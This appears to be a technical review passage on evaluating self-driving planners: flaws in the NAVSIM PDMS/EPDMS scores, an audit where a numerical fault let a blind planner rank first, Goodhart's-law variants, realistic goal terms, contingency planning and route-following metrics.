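DDC is driving-direction compliance, TLC is traffic-light compliance and LK is lane keeping. HC checks comfort over the recorded past and the simulated future together, and EC checks whether two successive plans lead to similar motion. The DDC gate adds the direction check whose absence led to the 42 wrong-way pairs.

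The official test also has a second stage. Before any planner runs, the benchmark renders camera images from a range of positions around the point the human reached after four seconds. The planner makes a new four-second plan from each position. The benchmark averages the scores of these new plans, giving most weight to those that start close to where the first plan ended, and multiplies the average by the first plan's score. If the first plan scores 0.9 and the second-stage average is 0.6, the final score is 0.54.

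The weight falls steeply with distance from the end of the first plan. With the setting that *CodeWAM* (2026) reports for the released code, a position half a metre away gets 29% of the weight of one exactly at the end, and a position one metre away gets less than 1%. The second stage therefore mostly tests whether the planner can continue from near the end of its own first plan.

Other cars now react to the ego, though pedestrians still follow the recording. Across 83 planners, a reduced version of EPDMS had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. The learned planners among them imitated human drives, so the correlation may not hold for planners trained on EPDMS.

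The two-stage test removes some of the misleading gains. ReCogDrive-2B, which had gained 0.042 in PDMS, went from 0.278 to 0.270 in two-stage EPDMS, which is within statistical noise. It left the road less often, but its score for consistency between successive plans fell from 0.764 to 0.329 in the first stage. NoRD still improved, from 0.178 to 0.257.

Other faults remain. Most components still have thresholds, and DiffusionDriveV2's candidates tied for the highest score in 269 of the 450 scenes. The benchmark still measures motion after the controller has smoothed it. The second stage would also miss a runaway like Qwen-Drive's, because it starts from speeds taken from similar human drives and the planner never receives its own speed error.

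Many of these improvements disappear when researchers apply EPDMS to the older, single-stage test set. ReCogDrive-2B still gained 0.019 there, even though its lane keeping got worse. Cao and colleagues discourage reporting EPDMS scores from that set.

### The audit that a blind planner won

In August 2026, *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* audited single-stage EPDMS. The audit included a deliberately bad planner called Ignore-All, which a useful score should rank last. Ignore-All receives the ego's current speed but no route and no information about other road users, and it drives straight ahead as if the road were empty.

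| Planner | EPDMS with faulty calculation | EPDMS with fault bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore-All | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Blind planner that follows the route | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Recorded human trajectory | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 73.7 | 85.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 67.1 | 86.2 |

The cause was the numerical fault mentioned earlier, which sent simulated cars kilometres off the road even when their plans were reasonable. With certain versions of the numerical software, the step that estimates the car's speed from its planned positions produced impossible values. In one case, it gave an initial speed of −491 m/s instead of about 12.5 m/s.

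The recorded human trajectory also failed under the same calculation, so the exemption for rules the human broke turned the planners' failures into passes. For Ignore-All, this happened in more than 99.9% of scenes for each of three checks: staying on the road, driving in the right direction and keeping to the lane. The scorer could no longer distinguish planners on any of these checks.

The collision checks still worked, but there were few collisions to detect because a car kilometres away rarely hits anyone. Ignore-All failed the collision check in 4.9% of scenes, while the human trajectory failed it in 10.7%, although the human drivers had not crashed.

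Both the numerical fault and the exemption were necessary for this result. When the auditors turned off the exemption, every planner they tested scored close to zero, which would have exposed the problem at once. When they replaced only the faulty solver, on 450 scenes, Ignore-All fell below the human trajectory and PDM-Closed.

The auditors found the fault on one type of computer with one set of software versions, and they do not know how many published scores it affected. At least one, a released planner's two-stage score of 41.7, seems unaffected, because the auditors got 41.74 with working software and 0.0 with the faulty versions. Cao and colleagues had already warned that a newer version of NumPy, a numerical library, can change the scores.

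### Which faults are cases of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail when people optimise it. Two of them match faults described here.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, but making an answer longer without adding information would not improve it.

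The missing direction term in PDMS fits this variant. Among planners trained by imitation, those with a higher PDMS tend to have better direction compliance. A blind network had a PDMS of 0.664 and a compliance of 0.904, TransFuser 0.839 and 0.980, and Qwen-Drive 0.879 and 0.987. Both probably rise because better planners copy human drivers more accurately in every respect. The 42 pairs show that direction itself has no effect on PDMS. Reinforcement learning raised ReCogDrive's PDMS by other means while its compliance fell.

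Regressional Goodhart arises because a proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest proxy value also favours large errors. If prediction errors are random, this describes a planner that drives the candidate with the highest predicted PDMS, with the prediction as the proxy and the true PDMS as the goal. In the earlier example, the scorer occasionally overrated plans that hit the pedestrian, and a larger pool of candidates made such a mistake more likely.

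*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as optimisation pushing a system outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. The reversals under playback look similar, but they are not a clear case because the execution method also changed. Adversarial Goodhart, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it, requires adversaries who try to game the proxy, and there is no evidence that any of these planners did so.

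Nobody had trained Ignore-All to score well, and fixing the software was enough to move it to last place, so the fault in the audit is not a case of Goodhart's law.

### Checks before a score becomes a target

Most of these faults could have been found before anyone trained on the score. The checks below draw on recommendations from Zhu and colleagues and from the auditors.

1. List the behaviours that matter and edit plans to make one of them worse at a time, as in the wrong-way pairs. If the score does not change, add the missing behaviour or measure it separately.
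2. Score a planner that ignores other road users and one that also ignores the route. If either beats competent planners, find out why before using the score for anything.
3. Record the software versions, compare each simulated path with its plan, and count how many failures the exemptions turn into passes. A simulated car that ends up kilometres from its planned position is easy to detect automatically.
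4. Keep the measurements behind the thresholds, such as peak jerk. Report progress separately for scenes in which the planner passes the gates.
5. Test the planner with at least two execution methods and with repeated replanning, and count collisions and road departures in each.
6. Repeat all of these checks on the optimised planner. A score that ranks imitation planners correctly may fail on the plans that training produces, so the comparison also needs measures of driving quality that the training did not use.

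A repaired score needs the same testing. Zhu and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail comfort term with three continuous versions, and DiffusionDriveV2 still beat its smoother predecessor under all three. The new terms could distinguish degrees of comfort, but they still measured the car's motion after the controller had smoothed it.

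## Choosing a goal that a car could have on the road

Without a goal term, nothing in the planning cost makes a stopped car start moving again. A planner stripped of the recorded endpoint therefore needs another goal, based only on what the car has when it decides, such as its route, its map and its own forecasts.

### Rewriting the cost

DiffStack's goal term was half the squared distance from the position the human driver reached after three seconds. A version for the road could penalise lost progress along the route instead:

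$$C = w_{coll}\,C_{coll} + w_{prog}\max(0,\; v_{lim}T - s_T) + 0.3\,C_{lat} + 0.3\,C_{head} + 1.0\,C_{eff}$$

Here s_T is the distance the plan covers along the assigned route within the horizon T, and v_lim is the speed limit. The new term penalises every metre by which the plan falls short of the distance the speed limit allows in that time. Driving faster than the limit brings no extra benefit.

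Other parts of the planner and the test have to change too. DiffStack considered only lanes near the recorded endpoint. The planner should instead consider lanes that lead to the next exit on the route. The rule for choosing test scenes must not use the endpoint either. The collision penalty also has to be large enough to make the car stop before the crosswalk even when the goal lies beyond it.

In the crosswalk example, the ego drives at 10 m/s toward a crosswalk 20 m ahead, and can either stop at 15 m or continue to 30 m. At a limit of 50 km/h, it could cover 41.7 m in three seconds. Suppose w_prog is 1 and a predicted collision adds 1,000 to a plan's cost. Stopping then has a cost of 93.3, with 26.7 for lost progress and 66.7 for effort. Continuing has a cost of 11.7 if the planner forecasts that the pedestrian will wait, and 1,011.7 if it forecasts that she will step out. So the chosen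 plan depends on the forecast, as it did with the 30 m goal.

The shape of the term also affects how strongly the planner is discouraged from stopping. The lost-progress term penalizes stopping by 15 points more than continuing. With DiffStack's squared term and a goal at 41.7 m, the difference would be 288 points.

### Four replacements

In the table, r(L) is the point L metres ahead on the route, Z is all the information available to the planner at decision time, and p_k is the probability of a possible goal g_k.

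| Replacement | Goal term | Information source | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route progress | $\max(0,\, v_{lim}T - s_T)$ | Route and speed limits | Pushes toward the limit where the car should go slower |
| Target point | $\lVert p_T - r(L) \rVert^2$ | Route planner | The point is off the lane or out of reach |
| Predicted endpoint | $\lVert p_T - \hat g(Z) \rVert^2$ | Network trained on human drives | Repeats the errors of the forecast |
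| Average over goals | $\sum_k p_k \lVert p_T - g_k \rVert^2$ | Several predicted endpoints | Aims between the goals |

Progress terms are common. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function*, describe DIPP, whose cost penalises the difference between the car's speed and the speed limit at every step. Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, reward speed along a path supplied by a route planner. Both still require checking where the route came from. The main weakness of a progress term is that the speed limit is often too fast. A junction turn with a 15 m radius is comfortable at about 5.5 m/s, but a 50 km/h limit is 13.9 m/s, so the term penalises the car for turning at a comfortable speed. Lowering the target speed on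 bends removes most of this problem.

A target point also shows the planner where to turn, but its distance ahead, L, affects the planned speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s would have to accelerate at 2.2 m/s² to reach a goal 40 m ahead in three seconds. Setting L to the current speed times the horizon avoids this, but then a stopped car has its goal at its own position and never moves. Using the point for direction and leaving speed to a progress term is safer.

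Points from a coarse route can also lie outside the lane. In the Odyssey simulator, the route planners receive can be metres off at corners. Gao and colleagues trained a version of their planner to recover from being pushed off course, and it came to depend more on the route. Of 12 turns that the original had driven cleanly, this version completed 2 with Odyssey's route and 11 with a lane-accurate route. When Gao and colleagues shifted the route at random during this training, the planner completed 6 of the 12 with Odyssey's route.

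A predicted endpoint, as used in GoalFlow's normal test, contains more information about the scene. But if the network wrongly predicts that the pedestrian will wait, it puts the goal at 30 m and the collision forecast shows the crosswalk as clear. The same mistake then affects both the goal and collision terms of the cost.

### Why averaging over goals fails

A planner that is unsure what the pedestrian will do might keep both endpoints and average the cost over them. With squared distances, this is equivalent to using a single goal in the middle. If ḡ is the probability-weighted average of the goals, then for any final position x

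$$\sum_k p_k \lVert x - g_k \rVert^2 = \lVert x - \bar g \rVert^2 + \sum_k p_k \lVert g_k - \bar g \rVert^2.$$

The last sum doesn't depend on the plan, so the planner can only reduce the distance to ḡ. At the crosswalk, with equal probabilities, ḡ is the midpoint, 22.5 m. The ego would brake steadily at 1.7 m/s² to end there, reaching the crosswalk after 2.5 seconds at nearly 6 m/s. This plan is dangerous if the pedestrian steps out and needlessly slow if she waits. The averaged goal lies short of the crosswalk only if the probability that she steps out is above two thirds.

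A network trained to predict one endpoint with a squared error has the same fault, because its best answer is also the average.

Using the distance to the nearest goal, instead of the average over goals, removes the pull toward the middle. Both 15 m and 30 m then have a goal cost of zero, so the choice between them depends on the other terms. Stopping has an effort cost of 66.7, and continuing has an expected collision cost of 1,000 times the probability of a collision. The planner would therefore drive on at any probability below 6.7%, which is far too high a risk of hitting someone. The collision penalty would have to be much larger, but then the ego would stop for almost every pedestrian near a kerb.

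### Separate plans with a shared start

The ego doesn't have to decide at once, because it will soon see what the pedestrian does. In contingency planning, the planner prepares a separate plan for each outcome but requires all of them to start with the same moves. *RACP* (2024) and Bouzidi and colleagues both use versions of this formula:

$$\min_{\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K} \sum_k p_k\, J_k(\tau_k) \quad \text{with } \tau_1,\dots,\tau_K \text{ identical until time } t_b.$$

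J_k is the planning cost if outcome k happens, and t_b is the branching time. With a progress term, the branches don't need separate endpoints, because the different forecasts are enough to make the plans differ.

The shared start prevents the planner from acting like an oracle, because if t_b were zero, each plan could use knowledge of its outcome from the first moment. Extending t_b to the whole horizon would leave a single plan for all outcomes.

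Suppose the pedestrian's intention becomes clear after one second. Both plans can start by braking at 1 m/s² for that second, which takes the ego 9.5 m forward and slows it to 9 m/s. If she steps out, the ego brakes at 3.9 m/s² and stops at the edge of the crosswalk. Without the early braking, it would have needed 5 m/s². If she waits, the ego returns to 10 m/s and ends at 29 m, only 1 m short of where it would have been if it had never slowed.

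The branching time is hard to choose. *RACP* points out that the method assumes the uncertainty is gone by then, and that the car may follow the wrong branch and crash if it isn't. Waiting too long is also risky, because one of the plans may no longer be possible. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes methods that wait until the forecasts are distinguishable, calculate the last safe moment to choose, or optimise the branching time together with the trajectory.

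In one intersection scene, Bouzidi and colleagues' planner needed 1.7 seconds to predict the other road users' intentions with enough confidence, but its preferred options were available for only 0.9 seconds. It therefore replaced the faster option with a more cautious one that allowed it to wait. At the crosswalk, if the ego vehicle keeps its speed and can brake at up to 5 m/s², it has one second to decide. To have 1.7 seconds, it would have to brake at 1.6 m/s² from the start.

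Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated 100 random merges among IDM cars.

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan for the most likely forecast | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.8 m/s |
| One plan that is safe under four forecasts | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.4 m/s |
| Two branches with a shared start | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.2 m/s |

The single safe plan and the branching planner both avoided collisions, but the single safe plan did so by giving up on merging more often. The branching planner still merged in 94% of runs without the check on how long the decision could wait, so these simulations provide little evidence about the value of that check. All the results come from tests with simple simulated drivers.

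*CoPlanner* (2025) extends the idea by generating several possible shared starts and testing each against several longer futures. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) extends it by also modeling how other road users respond to the ego vehicle.

*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximation that needs less computation. Its planner scores each candidate by its worst cost over all predicted outcomes for the first second, and by its probability-weighted average cost after that. The first moves therefore account for the worst predicted outcome, but each candidate is still a single trajectory, so its later part can be a compromise between outcomes. Frequent replanning would limit the harm, but the paper's nuScenes tests were open-loop and did not check this.

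### Whether planners follow the route

A realistic goal is useful only if the planner responds to it. Most tests can't show whether it does, because each scene comes with one command and the human driver's behaviour already matches that command.

*Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* adds commands that the human driver did not follow. The paper identifies 14,918 junctions in NAVSIM with at least two possible directions that the ego could reach within two seconds. For each direction, it builds a new route of about 80 m and rescores the candidate trajectories against that route. The test set has 1,512 junction scenes and 3,531 combinations of scene and command.

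The navigation score, NAVI, is 1 if the plan's last point lies on any lane of the commanded route and 0 otherwise. The paper combines it with PDMS in a controllability measure:

$$CM = \frac{1}{|C'|}\sum_{c \in C'} NAVI(\tau^c) \times PDMS(\tau^c).$$

C′ is the set of possible commands in a scene, and τ^c is the plan for command c. A safe plan that takes the wrong exit scores zero.

The table shows the planners before and after the researchers added junctions with alternative commands to the training data. NaviHydra is the paper's own planner.

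| Planner | Commands followed (%) | PDMS | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | 62.8 → 70.2 | 68.8 → 61.8 | 49.9 → 48.6 |
| TransFuser | 67.5 → 81.5 | 83.4 → 72.6 | 59.4 → 62.6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 69.6 → 74.8 | 91.4 → 88.3 | 63.8 → 66.5 |
| NaviHydra | 73.9 → 87.6 | 91.4 → 88.0 | 67.6 → 77.5 |

Hydra-MDP scored 91.4 on PDMS but did not follow 30% of the commands in the test. Over 40% of the test commands were the human's own. If Hydra-MDP followed nearly all of those, it did not follow about half of the alternatives.

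The extra training made every planner follow more commands but lowered every PDMS. SSR lost so much driving quality that its combined score fell. NaviHydra's result needs a second check because NAVI was one of its training targets. Without that target, NaviHydra followed 64.8% of commands instead of 87.6%. NAVI is also computed from only the last point of a four-second plan, so a car that stops before the junction could pass whatever the command.

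Richer instructions are another option. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, first showed that TransFuser's command has little effect on its NAVSIM score, which was 84.0 with the correct command, 84.4 with none and 84.7 with random ones.

Hua and colleagues then replaced the command with two inputs like those a phone's navigation app shows. The first is a path of points along the road's centreline, up to 40 m ahead. The second is turn-by-turn text that gives the current action, its distance and expected time, and the next action, with details such as "enter the left-turn lane" where needed. A vision-language model chose the actions from the route and camera images. They tested combinations of these inputs on their own planner.

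| Navigation input | PDMS |
|---|---|
| None | 85.9 |
| Driving command | 86.1 |
| Turn-by-turn text | 86.4 |
| Path of four points, 10 m apart | 87.7 |
| Path and text | 88.2 |

The path accounts for most of the gain. Eight points 5 m apart scored 87.2, slightly worse than four. Hua and colleagues attribute this to a dense path restricting the car when it has to go around obstacles. They report no confidence intervals, so the half-point differences are weak evidence.

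A car on the road could not have all of the information in the text either, because Hua and colleagues calculated the duration of each action from the recorded future trajectory. Like the nuScenes command, the text could reveal that the driver waited before turning. A car could instead estimate each duration from the distance and the speed limit. Hua and colleagues added heavy noise to the path to limit privileged information, but the text needs a separate correction.

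NAVSIM may also understate the value of navigation. Running garage without its route lowered its EPDMS by less than half a point, while in closed loop it reduced the share of turns garage made by 7 to 29 percentage points. Gao and colleagues explain that a plan that goes straight on at the start of a turn often stays on the road for the full four seconds. In one scene where the human turned right, garage scored 0.98 with its route, which made it turn, and 0.95 without the route, when it planned to go straight.

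In closed loop, a planner has to choose the exit and complete the turn. Four released planners made successful plans for 86 to 95% of NAVSIM's turns but passed only 9 to 68% of the turns in Gao and colleagues' three simulators. One of them, WA-JEPA, largely ignores its command. It took the correct exit at 86% of Odyssey junctions with only one possible exit, but at 65% of those with more than one.

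But a better goal would not fix most of the failed turns. Cars often left the road while attempting the correct turn. Placing garage's target points exactly on the human's path fixed 6 of 12 failed turns, but a placebo change fixed 4. A closed-loop test of goal-following should therefore count wrong exits separately from turns the car attempted but didn't complete.

### Fitting the weights again

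Cost weights fitted with the true endpoint as the goal, like DiffStack's, depend on that endpoint, so they need to be refitted when the goal changes. DIPP learns its weights without an endpoint in the cost. Training compares the planner's trajectory with the human driver's and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The learned weights cover speed, comfort and lane-keeping, but Huang and colleagues fixed the penalties for collisions and red lights at large values. This is sensible because human drivers rarely crash, so their recordings contain little evidence about how large a collision penalty should be.

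Huang and colleagues trained on 80% of their 10,156 scenes and used the other 20% for both validation and open-loop testing. If researchers choose settings on the same scenes they report, the result can look better than it is. A safer procedure uses three sets of logs, keeping all scenes from one drive in the same set:

1. Fit the weights on the first set with the realistic goal in place.
2. Compare settings on the second set in closed loop, using collisions, road departures and route progress.
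3. Run the chosen planner once on the third set and report that result.

The second step matters because fitting to human trajectories still rewards resemblance to the recording, even when the goal is realistic.

### A reporting form

The form below lists what a reader needs to know to judge whether a result applies to a real car. The last column contains the entries for DiffStack's main open-loop test.

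| Item | What to report | Example: DiffStack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal source | How the code computes the goal, and from what data | Recorded ego position after 3 s |
| Route source | Map, navigation system or recorded drive, and any positions or times it reveals | Lanes near the recorded endpoint |
| Agent futures | Whose movements the planner forecasts, and whose it receives from the recording | Forecast for the nearest vehicle, recorded movements for all others |
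| Tuning data | Logs used to fit and select the weights, and the goal in place at the time | Weights set by hand |
| Traffic type | Open loop, replayed or reactive, with pedestrians listed separately | Open loop |
| Execution method | Controller, vehicle model and replanning interval | None, each plan scored as planned |
| Result with privileged inputs | Score and interval, with each privileged input named | Hindsight cost of −1.86 (×10⁻²), standard error 0.04 |
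| Result without privileged inputs | Same scenes and score, with weights frozen and then refitted | Not reported |
| Difference | Average over paired scenes, with an interval that treats each log as one unit | Unknown |
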